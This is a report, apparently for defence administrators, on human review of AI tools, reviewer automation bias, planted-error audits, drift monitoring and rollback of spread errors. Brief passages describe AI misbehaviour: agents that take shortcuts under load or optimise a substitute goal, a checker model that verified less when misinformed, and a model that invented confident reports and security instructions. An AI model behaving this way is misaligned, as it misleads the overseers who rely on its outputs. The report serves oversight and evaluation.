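The best military evidence comes from an aircraft identification task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. The cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer.

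On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages also count trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the trials appear to include cadets who started with the right answer and had nothing to change. The 516 cadet trials nearly match the number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or 519).

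The experiment also does not show that military training made the difference, because the civilians took part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Their answers came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In it, people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew the most were better at judging when to rely on it. A short introductory course may therefore not be enough.

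A trial with a language model had similar results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

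Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9%, and those given flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores in the three sound cases, scores in the three flawed cases fell by about 28 points.

Office work looks more like the task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The rules for a valid figure were at the bottom of the screen. The researchers labelled the figures as AI output but had written the errors themselves.

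| Error in the suggested figure | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | 77% |
| Breaks one of the rules | 31% |

Most people could compare two numbers, but few noticed that a number taken from the table did not meet the definition. Citing a superseded regulation or using a near-synonym for a legal term is also this harder kind of error.

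### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. The miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common.

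Reviewers miss errors partly because approving a doubtful item is usually the right guess. Suppose odd dates are four times as common in wrong personnel files as in correct ones. If half of all files are wrong, a file with an odd date has an 80% chance of being wrong. If 1% of files are wrong, the chance is about 4%. A clerk who approves the file will then be right about 24 times out of 25, so telling clerks to be more careful does little.

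A more accurate tool can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. If a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its reviewers catch only 40% of errors instead of 70% as a result, the share of outputs with an undetected error falls from 3% to 0.6%. This is a clear improvement, but it is a fivefold reduction rather than the tenfold reduction in the tool's own error rate.

### Two reviewers may be little better than one

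Offices often respond to missed errors by adding a second signature. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and work independently, they both miss 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and follows it, the pair misses 30%, the same as one reviewer alone. If the second reviewer does this half the time and checks independently otherwise, the pair misses 19.5%.

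Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second prevents copying, but both may still miss the same errors. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each reviewer catches 70% overall, but two reviewers working separately would both miss about 15% of all errors (0.05² of the easy ones and 0.55² of the hard ones). A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a mechanic who checks a supply clerk's work, may help more than another clerk.

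A majority vote can miss more errors than a single reviewer. In the experiment where 10% of the cells were cancerous, the majority of seven people missed more cancerous cells than one person did, because each person was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it. For rare and serious errors, an office can instead stop an output if any one reviewer objects, and accept the extra false alarms.

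### Ten times the files, the same staff

Suppose four clerks each have six hours a day to read files, or 1,440 minutes in total. With 120 files a day, they have 12 minutes per file. If an AI tool raises output to 1,200 files a day and nobody hires more clerks, they have 72 seconds per file.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory to estimate what this does to the catch rate. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

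*P* = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ).

With κ = 10, a clerk with 12 minutes per file finds 70% of the errors, and one with 72 seconds finds 11%. If 2% of the files are wrong, the number of missed errors rises from less than one a day to about 21.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula leaves out the time it takes to open a file and find its source. If that takes a minute, the clerk has 12 seconds left to search and finds 2% of the errors. The team would do better to read one file in 10 for the full 12 minutes, which would find about 7% of all the errors. If it could pick the tenth of the files that contained half of the errors, it would find about 33%.

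Making errors easier to find has a larger effect. Linking each claim in a draft to its source might cut κ from 10 minutes to 2. A clerk with 72 seconds would then find 45% of the errors. An office can estimate κ for its own files by planting errors and timing how long people take to find them.

### Is a "human in the loop" a safeguard?

Officials often answer concerns about AI by promising a human in the loop, meaning a person takes part in each decision. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times that a person who only approves a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". Nobody can concentrate for long on a job that mostly involves doing nothing, and the person's skills decline.

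Dickerson's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with an obscure error message, and the operator had to press "P" to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, some operators pressed it dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the software did malfunction, they pressed it again. There were six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

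*Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024) describes a related argument by Ben Green that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise a faulty algorithm, because the organisation points to the reviewer instead of fixing the fault.

The reply to these criticisms is that they apply to badly designed review. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, tested people on reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. The three experiments had more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). In the third, half of the participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reported that this group rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others.

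Dickerson is right about people who do nothing but approve, but the speech-recognition notes show that reviewers can remove most errors under better conditions. However, even with bonuses and instant feedback, people in the puzzle experiment accepted more than half of the faulty advice, so an office should not rely on human review alone to protect against an error that could kill someone.

DoD may not know how well its reviewers perform. In March 2026, Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence that the department was working to keep users of AI tools sharp or monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior official suggested the pace of deployment was the reason.

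### Four designs and what they cost

The costs below are for the office with four clerks and 1,200 files a day.

| Design | Main benefit | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges before seeing the tool's answer | The tool cannot influence the first judgement | 12 hours a day for 5% of the files | Too slow for every file |
| Office plants known errors | Measures the catch rate | About 15 minutes of reading a day for 12 errors, plus time to write them | Covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant |
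| Uncertain cases go to specialists | Puts the best reviewers on the hardest files | Possibly more hours than the whole team has | Misses errors the tool is confident about |
| Reviewers get authority and time to reject | Makes rejection a real option | 36 more clerks, or far fewer files | Some false rejections |

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the tool's answer makes sense when a person can decide alone, such as whether a sergeant qualifies for a course. Promotion board members can score a file before they see the tool's score. The West Point cadets judged first and rarely followed wrong advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion alongside the image and often followed it when it was wrong. The people and tasks differed too much to prove that the order caused these results. An office can test whether order matters by randomly assigning files to each order and comparing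 the errors that get through.

Judging first takes as long as doing the work by hand, so it saves no time on the files it covers. Doing it for 60 files a day would take half of this office's available reading time.

Sending uncertain cases to specialists depends on how well the tool identifies cases it may have got wrong, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,200 files a day and 12 minutes per review, that would mean 470 or 355 reviews, taking 94 or 71 hours, when the four clerks have only 24 hours between them. A buyer should therefore ask how many cases the tool will send to people at the required error rate.

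Some errors will never reach the specialists because the tool gives wrong answers with high confidence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of US food benefit payments. When the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which also finds errors in unflagged cases, raised that number to 27. Specialists should therefore also receive a random sample of the files the tool handled with high confidence.

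Reviewers who have the authority to reject files are likely to use it less if rejecting a file takes much more work than approving it. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants accepted more wrong figures than the others did, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. If a missed error matters more than a needless query, reviewers should be able to return a file with one click and a short reason, and leave the correction to someone else. Managers should also not judge reviewers by the number of files they clear.

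What managers tell reviewers about the tool can also affect how much they rely on it. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they said testing was still under way, although the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Lijo found a stronger effect in an AI model that was checking another model's drafts. When given a tenth of the drafts' real error rate, the checker verified seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People may not behave the same way, but managers should give reviewers the measured error rate for their own task and avoid general praise such as "fully tested".

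*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested an easy remedy, adding a language model's written analysis to an AI's recommendations. The analysis did not significantly change how accurate people were or how much they relied on wrong advice.

### Planting errors

A planted error is a known mistake that somebody puts into a reviewer's normal queue. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%, and probably between 55% and 82%. The office can use that rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If the same reviewers found 42 real errors that month, there were probably about 60 in total, and they missed about 18.

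This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, an office that planted only wrong digits would report a catch rate of 82%. If half of its real errors were wrong digits and the other half broke a rule, the true rate would be about 57%. The office should therefore copy its planted errors from those found in past audits and report the catch rate for each type.

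Planting errors also makes reviewers more alert, because errors become less rare. Epping and colleagues tested a version of this with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned at once whether they had judged those correctly. Of the other images, 20% showed a cancerous cell. When the share among the known images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. The gain may disappear if the planting stops, so an office should keep planting errors as long as it relies on the measured catch rate.

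The researchers also asked some participants to estimate the probability that a cell was cancerous rather than answer yes or no. Majority votes by nine people had missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When the researchers averaged the probabilities and corrected them using the known images, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with roughly 3% false alarms. Few offices can assign nine reviewers to a file, but one reviewer can enter "30% likely to be wrong", and the office can send such files for a second look.

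Immediate feedback may matter more than money. Beck and colleagues offered the most accurate tenth of their participants a bonus, awarded after the task, and it made no difference. Shaw and Nave combined a bonus with instant feedback, and participants rejected faulty advice twice as often. The two studies used different tasks, so this is only a hint, but feedback on planted errors costs almost nothing.

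Planting errors to test reviewers can itself cause a silent failure if, for example, a false torque value reaches a mechanic. The office should plant errors only in copies, keep a list of those copies hidden from reviewers, and have software block the release of every file on the list. Reviewers should know that planted errors exist, but not where they are. If managers use the results to punish reviewers, the reviewers may start rejecting anything that looks slightly odd.

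An office can run the same test before it adopts a tool. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes that the armed forces assess the readiness of users as well as the technology, including whether users trust it too much or too little. The share of planted errors that users catch would be one way to measure this.

### What the approval records can show

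Signs of failing review appear in the log. One reviewer may approve nearly 100% of files while colleagues with similar work reject 3%. Rejections may fall whenever the queue grows. A reviewer may also approve files too quickly to have read them. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word file takes 12 minutes to read, so a person who approves it after 15 seconds has had time to read about 60 words.

A long approval time is weaker evidence of care, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or not. A short time can be legitimate if software has already compared every figure with its source and the reviewer has only one exception to settle.

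The rejection rate is the figure that managers most easily misread. It is roughly the tool's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate, so a low value can mean that the tool is good or that the reviewers are not paying attention. Two offices with 1,000 files each could have identical records:

| | Good tool, careful reviewers | Poor tool, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Files with an error | 10 | 100 |
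| Share of errors caught | 90% | 9% |
| Files rejected | 9 | 9 |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 91 |

The office with careful reviewers and the office with inattentive ones both report that people approved 99.1% of the tool's output, and the second may present this as evidence that its tool is accurate. Planting 20 errors in each office's files would probably show the difference, because the careful reviewers would catch about 18 and the inattentive ones about two. If a reviewer approves planted errors, the office should have someone else check a random sample of that reviewer's approvals in full. It should also look at the reviewer's workload before blaming them, because they may have had only 72 seconds for each file.

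## Monitoring a fielded tool and undoing errors that have spread

A reviewer who sees one file at a time may not notice that a tool has begun to make a new kind of mistake. The tool may have passed every test before the office introduced it, but forms, rules, equipment and models change afterwards. The office therefore has to keep measuring the tool's overall performance and needs a plan for repairing the records when it finds a fault.

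### Uptime, usage and satisfaction

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates two kinds of monitoring that offices often confuse. Operational monitoring checks whether the service runs consistently, and functionality monitoring checks whether it still works as intended.

Uptime measures only whether a tool is running. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that run language models, describes silent failures that return "200 OK", the web's standard code for success, and pass every health check. For example, a provider could substitute a cheaper model without any change in error codes or response times.

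Usage shows that people find a tool convenient or have no alternative, but it doesn't show that the tool is accurate, since a clerk who believes a wrong answer will keep coming back. Satisfaction scores have the same weakness because users can only rate what they can judge. They may give a good rating to a wrong torque value if it arrives quickly and is clearly presented. Participants in NIST's workshops also said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. An office should still read complaints, because a specific complaint can show that a tool is wrong, but it shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the tool is right.

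### What to measure instead

| Measure | Example | Earliest warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of personnel files with a scanned attachment | Same day | A new rule that makes the old answer wrong |
| Outputs | Share of sergeants listed as qualified for a course | Same day | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| Delayed ground truth | Whether a part failed within the forecast period | Weeks to years | Cases where acting on the output hid the outcome, as with removed parts |
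| Audit sample | 100 random records checked against the originals | Next audit | Rare errors, and errors that the auditors overlook |

Inputs and outputs are easy to track because software can count them. But *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cautions that these indirect measures may miss the drift that matters, and that the outcome data needed to reveal it may not be available. The audit sample fills part of that gap by providing ground truth without the wait for outcome data.

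### A drift statistic worked by hand

The standardised mean difference measures how far an input has moved since the tool's test. For an input that is either present or absent, with a share *p*₁ at the time of the test and *p*₂ now, it is

SMD = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / 2].

Suppose 10% of files had a scanned attachment when the office tested its tool, and 15% have one this month.

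1. The difference is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05.
2. The two variances are 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Their average is about 0.109.
3. The square root of 0.109 is 0.33, so the SMD is 0.05 / 0.33 = 0.15.

Analysts often treat a value above 0.1 or below −0.1 as a notable shift, so someone should find out where the extra scans come from and whether the tool can read them. A fixed threshold is more useful here than a significance test. At 60,000 files a month, even a rise from 10% to 10.4% would be statistically significant, and the office would spend all year investigating trivial changes.

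The SMD can't detect a change in the right answer. If a new regulation makes certificates expire after three years, the files look the same as before, but the tool's old rule is now wrong. The SMD also misses changes in small groups. If reservists make up 5% of the files and the share of scans among their files jumps from 10% to 40%, the overall share rises only from 10% to 11.5%, for an SMD of 0.05. The office would have to calculate the statistic separately for reservists to detect the jump. The SMD also can't detect that the vendor has replaced the model, because the inputs stay the same.

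### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score to predict which patients are likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, measured the score's performance on more than 5 million patients a year. They applied the same formula to every year's data, so any change in performance came from changes in the patients and their care.

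| | Scores from December 2016 | Scores from December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged as high-risk | 9.99% | 9.99% |
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Patients who entered hospital or died | 3.76% | 2.97% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.87% | 89.87% |
| Share of flags that were right | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The tool produced an estimated 18,288 more false alarms, but someone who watched only its outputs or overall accuracy would have seen no change. The number of flags could not change because the system always flags roughly the top tenth of patients. Accuracy stayed level because the share of patients correctly flagged fell by 0.40 percentage points while the share correctly left unflagged rose by the same amount.

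Among patients the tool flagged as high-risk, the share who received a palliative care visit also looked steady, staying between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. But among those who received a visit, the share whom the tool had flagged wrongly rose from 61% to 69%.

Almost all the drift came with the COVID-19 pandemic, when people used hospitals differently. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the three years before the pandemic, so a tool that is stable in peacetime may still drift in a war.

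The SMD would have given a warning, because 19 of the score's inputs shifted notably, including hospital admissions and the use of telehealth. But it would not have identified the cause, since the model drifted just as much when the researchers retrained it without those inputs. An office should treat a shifted input as a reason to audit the outputs. It should also find out why the outputs have changed before retraining the model, because a model retrained on an unusual year may do badly afterward.

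This was one health score in one civilian department, but drift is common elsewhere. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites Vela and colleagues, who found some loss of performance over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and data.

### Seven ways agents fail in service

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven failures in AI agents and rates whether five standard measures, including accuracy, would detect them. It finds that no measure would detect more than two, and then only partly or late. The military examples below are illustrative.

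| Failure | Back-office example | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps build on an early error | The tool opens the wrong J. Smith's file and processes it perfectly | Audit from the original request, not from the last step |
| Another system supplies incomplete data | A pay tool uses last month's record when the database is slow | Count stored and default values |
| Outputs become repetitive | A job tool recommends the same few posts to everyone | Count the different posts it recommends |
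| The answer depends on the channel | A web form and a chatbot disagree about eligibility | Send the same case through both |
| The decision is right but the explanation is wrong | A rejection cites a missing course that had no effect | Add the course and see whether the result changes |
| The tool takes shortcuts under load | It skips attachments at the end of the month | Compare errors in busy and quiet periods |
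| The tool meets a substitute goal | Drafts become easier to approve but less accurate | Audit facts, not approval rates |

The ratings are Pandey's own judgement, based on experience with large commercial systems whose data the paper does not publish. The paper's most striking result, a 6.5-fold fall in the diversity of outputs while accuracy stayed flat, comes from a simulation. Pandey generated five weekly sets of 100 outputs, cut the number of output categories from 20 to three, and held accuracy at 0.86 to 0.88. The simulation shows that outputs can lose diversity without accuracy falling, but it is not evidence that this happened in a real system, although Bajaj presents it as empirical data. Pandey was also the second rater for Bajaj's incident study, so the two papers should not count as independent support for each other.

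The diversity score, which is the number of different categories divided by the number of outputs, fell from 20/100 to 3/100. Pandey also calculated entropy, which measures how evenly outputs are spread. It fell only from 0.965 to 0.867, apparently because the calculation compares each week with the categories still in use. Against the original 20 categories, entropy would have fallen to about 0.32. An office that copies these measures should keep a fixed list of categories.

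### Alarms that were never switched on

Automatic checks can also fail silently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that its author runs, each lasting between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks, most of which kept passing while it was failing. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures.

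In one case, a program saved error messages instead of data. A language model turned them into a confident report on a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, an AI company, and sent it to the user as a routine digest.

Wu also found that 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months, so they always passed. The problem emerged when someone deliberately broke a rule and no alarm went off. An office can test its own monitor the same way, by feeding it a file of blank records or last year's regulation and seeing whether anyone gets an alert.

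The system had one operator, and Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed, so the 70% does not apply to systems in general. But a review of the first 15 incidents supports keeping people involved, because automatic checks are better at catching repeats of known faults than new ones. The existing checks could not have fully prevented any of the 15, while checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 if they happened again.

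### When the vendor changes the model

DoD staff may see the same screen from one month to the next but get a different AI model. On 31 August 2026, DoD announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In September, the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that the department had stopped using Anthropic's Claude models by early October, later than planned because they were built into several systems.

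A tool can also get worse while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how three changes to the software around the model harmed its programming assistant in March and April 2026. One change, an instruction to keep answers short, passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance. The company at first could not reproduce the problems users reported. Freezing the model's version therefore helps but is not enough, and the veterans' score shows that even a fixed formula can drift.

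Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that the organisation using a model decide when to adopt an update, instead of leaving this to the vendor. An office could apply their method as follows:

1. Write down what the tool must do, with a limit for each requirement. For example, it must find every required certificate.
2. Build a fixed set of test cases with known answers, grouped by the harm an error would cause.
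3. Run the set several times on the current version and save the results. If a model gets a case wrong one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, and five runs will miss it 33% of the time.
4. Run the same set on the new version before anyone uses it, and compare each group separately.
5. Keep the old version if any group falls below its limit.

The third and fourth steps matter because an average can improve while an important group gets worse. Suppose an office has 300 test cases.

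| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 276 | 9 | 285 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 288 | 12 | 300 |

The office should reject the new version if the nine new errors all come from the 30 cases with a scanned certificate. The tool would then misread 30% of those cases, even though its overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96% and a vendor could honestly call it better.

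Chishti and colleagues tried their approach on several Claude models with 25 prompts and found failures in particular groups, especially in tasks that required a strict format. One piece of database code passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They suspected a silent update, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could have been chance.

*RADE* (2026) suggests also counting the test cases in which the type of outcome changes, such as from an answer to a refusal, and inspecting each one. This count cannot replace scoring for correctness, because it misses a change from "60 newton metres" to "45 newton metres", which are both answers. *RADE* also recommends adding fresh cases, since a fixed set gradually stops resembling current work.

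An office that needs to change both the model and its instructions should test each change alone before testing them together. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing both at once as the riskiest kind of update, because nobody can tell which change caused a new error. It also recommends running the fixed cases continuously, since a vendor may update a model without notice.

Software should save with every output a record of the time, the model's exact identifier, the version of the instructions and settings, the edition of any document it used, and the systems that received the result. If the vendor doesn't reveal an exact identifier, the time and the latest test results are the next best evidence. The record takes little effort to keep, and without it a later search for errors has to cover everything the tool has ever produced.

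### An audit schedule for 2,000 records a day

A personnel tool with the error rates from the errors-in-circulation example would let 12 wrong records a day past the checks. If each audit found and corrected all of them, errors would build up from zero again after each audit, and the files would hold an average of 540 wrong records with quarterly audits and 42 with weekly ones.

To find every error, software would have to compare every record with its source. People can check only a sample, and a sample of 100 records would contain fewer than one of these errors on average. A sample is still useful because it can reveal an error whose cause also affected other records, and staff can then search for all of them.

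Suppose an update makes the tool misread scanned certificates, introducing errors into 3% of its records, or 60 a day. The office can check at most 1,300 records a quarter, and each audit samples the latest day's work.

| | One audit a quarter | One audit a week |
|---|---|---|
| Records checked each time | 1,300 | 100 |
| Chance that an audit includes the fault | Almost 100% | 95% |
| Average time until discovery | 46 days | 4 days |
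| Wrong records by then | 2,730 | 230 |

Splitting the same work into weekly audits instead of quarterly ones cuts the damage by more than 90%. The advantage is smaller for rarer faults. If the fault spoiled only 0.5% of records, weekly audits would take about two weeks to find it, and it would spoil about 140 records by then, compared with 455 under quarterly audits. If auditors recognise only half of the spoiled records they see, one weekly audit has a 78% chance of finding the 3% fault.

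At 12 minutes a record, the weekly sample takes 20 hours. A full schedule might look like this:

| When | Check | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Software counts blanks, default values and types of output | Find broken data feeds |
| Every week | Staff check 100 random records, and software reruns the fixed test cases | Find new faults and unannounced updates |
| Every month | Staff check 59 records from one small group, such as reservists | Find a 5% error rate in that group |
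| Every quarter | Staff pool the weekly audits and score old outputs whose outcomes are now known | Estimate the error rate and detect slow drift |
| Before each planned change | Software runs the fixed test cases on the new version | Decide whether to adopt it |

If auditors found eight errors in the 1,300 records they checked over a quarter, the estimated error rate would be 0.6%, and the true rate would probably be between 0.3% and 1.2%. A single week's sample would be too small to give an estimate that narrow.

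### Deciding in advance when to stop

Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what to do once monitoring found an anomaly. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting two thresholds beforehand, one that triggers an investigation and one that suspends the tool if safety is at risk.

The office might investigate if the weekly sample of 100 contains three errors and stop the tool if it contains four or more. At the normal error rate of 0.6%, chance alone would produce three or more errors about once a year and four or more about once in six years. If the true rate jumped to 5%, the first audit would have a 74% chance of stopping the tool. A lower threshold would catch more faults but interrupt work more often.

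Severe errors need a separate rule that doesn't depend on the error count. A single wrong blood group, for example, should immediately stop the tool from processing that field. The office should also name a person who can stop the tool, and a deputy, so that no one has to wait for permission when a threshold is reached.

### Correcting errors that have spread

Suppose the vendor makes the update without notice and the weekly audit finds a misread certificate four days later. By then the tool has processed 8,000 records and made errors in 240 of them. Switching it off prevents another 60 errors the next day but doesn't correct the existing 240. Clerks and other software will keep using the incorrect records, and the errors will become harder to trace as people copy them. The office should act in this order.

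1. Stop or restrict the tool. If the fault affects only scanned files, clerks can process those by hand while the tool does the rest. Until someone has confirmed that limit, a full stop is safer. The office should also pause automatic transfers to other systems, and save the logs before anyone reinstalls or updates anything.

2. Find every record the tool touched. The version record yields the 8,000 files, and about 800 of them contain a scan. Staff check all 800 against the originals. They also check a random 299 of the other 7,200, in case the fault is wider than it looks. Even if those are all correct, about 70 of the 7,200 could still be wrong. Staff then sample records from just before the update to confirm the starting date.

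3. Identify the downstream users. The transfer logs show which databases received the records, but not who pasted a line into a briefing. The office has to ask the people who opened or exported the files, and list the decisions they based on them, such as who got a place on a course.

4. Correct the original records, then the copies. If staff correct a copy first, the next automatic update may restore the wrong value. Each holder should confirm the correction, because general notices are easy to ignore. If the 240 records have three copies each and holders correct 95% of those, 36 wrong copies remain. A second comparison a week later can catch some of them, as well as any original that an old copy has overwritten.

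5. Tell the people affected. Each sergeant whose certificate the tool missed needs to know what was wrong, between which dates, and which decisions relied on it. Correcting the file does not give back a lost place on a course, so someone has to reopen that decision. Commanders who used the totals need the corrected figures. Any official incident report that the rules require goes out at this stage or earlier if its deadline demands.

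6. Keep the wrong outputs out of later training data. Staff should label them and store them separately, because deleting them would destroy evidence. The reviewers' approvals of those outputs need the same label, or a later model may learn that the wrong answers were right. Stored chats and temporary files count too. In Wu's system, an automatic alert remained in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings.

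Before restarting the tool, the office adds examples of the fault to its fixed test cases and runs the full set again. The office may be able to return to the previous version, only if the vendor still offers it. A larger weekly sample makes sense for the first few weeks after the restart.

### Practising without the tool

A manual fallback, the way staff do the work while the tool is off, may have to last for months. After the order in March 2026 to remove Claude, some DoD staff went back to searching large data sets by hand with programs such as Excel, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). One contractor said recertifying systems could take months, and the head of another company estimated 12 to 18 months for a replacement system.

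Few offices could keep up by hand. The four clerks from the review example can process only 120 of the 2,000 records that come in each day, so their backlog would grow by 1,880 a day. Keeping up would take 67 clerks. The office has to decide beforehand which records to process first, perhaps those that affect pay and medical care, and know where it could borrow more clerks.

A written plan can fail without anyone noticing. In Wu's longest silent failure, backups to an external drive did not work for 60 days. In an office, the equivalent might be an expired password for the old database, or a form that nobody has updated since the tool arrived. Clerks also forget how to do work they no longer do.

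A drill exposes these problems while the tool is still available. Once a quarter, the four clerks could spend three hours processing new records without it, which would cover about 60 files. They should work from the original documents and use only the accounts, forms and manuals they would have in a real stoppage. Afterwards they compare their results with the tool's and settle each disagreement by checking the original documents. The office learns how long the work takes by hand and what is missing from the plan, and after several drills it can estimate the error rate of the manual process.

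## What defence rules require and who enforces them

An office that audits its tool every week and rehearses a stoppage every quarter does more than most rules require. US rules for back-office AI come from several documents. Which one applies depends largely on the computer system the tool belongs to, and much less on the harm its errors could do.

### One tool, two rulebooks

Which rules apply depends on whether a system is legally a "national security system". The U.S. Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023) applies the term to government information systems used for intelligence, codes and codebreaking, command and control of forces, equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, or work critical to military or intelligence missions. The mission-critical category excludes "routine administrative and business applications", such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel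 management. A related definition in an earlier law, reproduced by OpenJurist, has the same exclusion but also covers any system that the government keeps classified for national defence.

AI outside these systems comes under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money and manage technology. The memorandum binds the military departments as well as civilian ones, so a tool that sorts army personnel files on an ordinary network is subject to the same rules as one at the Department of Agriculture.

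| Tool | Likely rules | Likely risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that drafts reports on an unclassified network | OMB | Ordinary |
| The same chatbot on a classified network | National security | Depends on the national security policy |
| Tool that screens files for promotion | OMB | High-impact |
| Forecast of demand for brake assemblies | OMB | Usually ordinary |
| Gearbox monitor built into a combat helicopter | National security | Depends on the national security policy |
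| Gearbox forecast run from a maintenance database | Arguable | High-impact if OMB's rules apply |

DoD's lawyers may read some of these cases differently. A tool's owner should get the lawyers' interpretation in writing and ask again if the tool moves, because a chatbot copied to a classified network falls under different rules even if its software is unchanged.

### What OMB requires

OMB calls AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, employment or safety. It presumes that tools for pay, promotion, performance management and reassignment in federal employment are high-impact. A tool can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, so the memorandum would cover the Army's scoring of evaluation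 reports but not its check for a required course.

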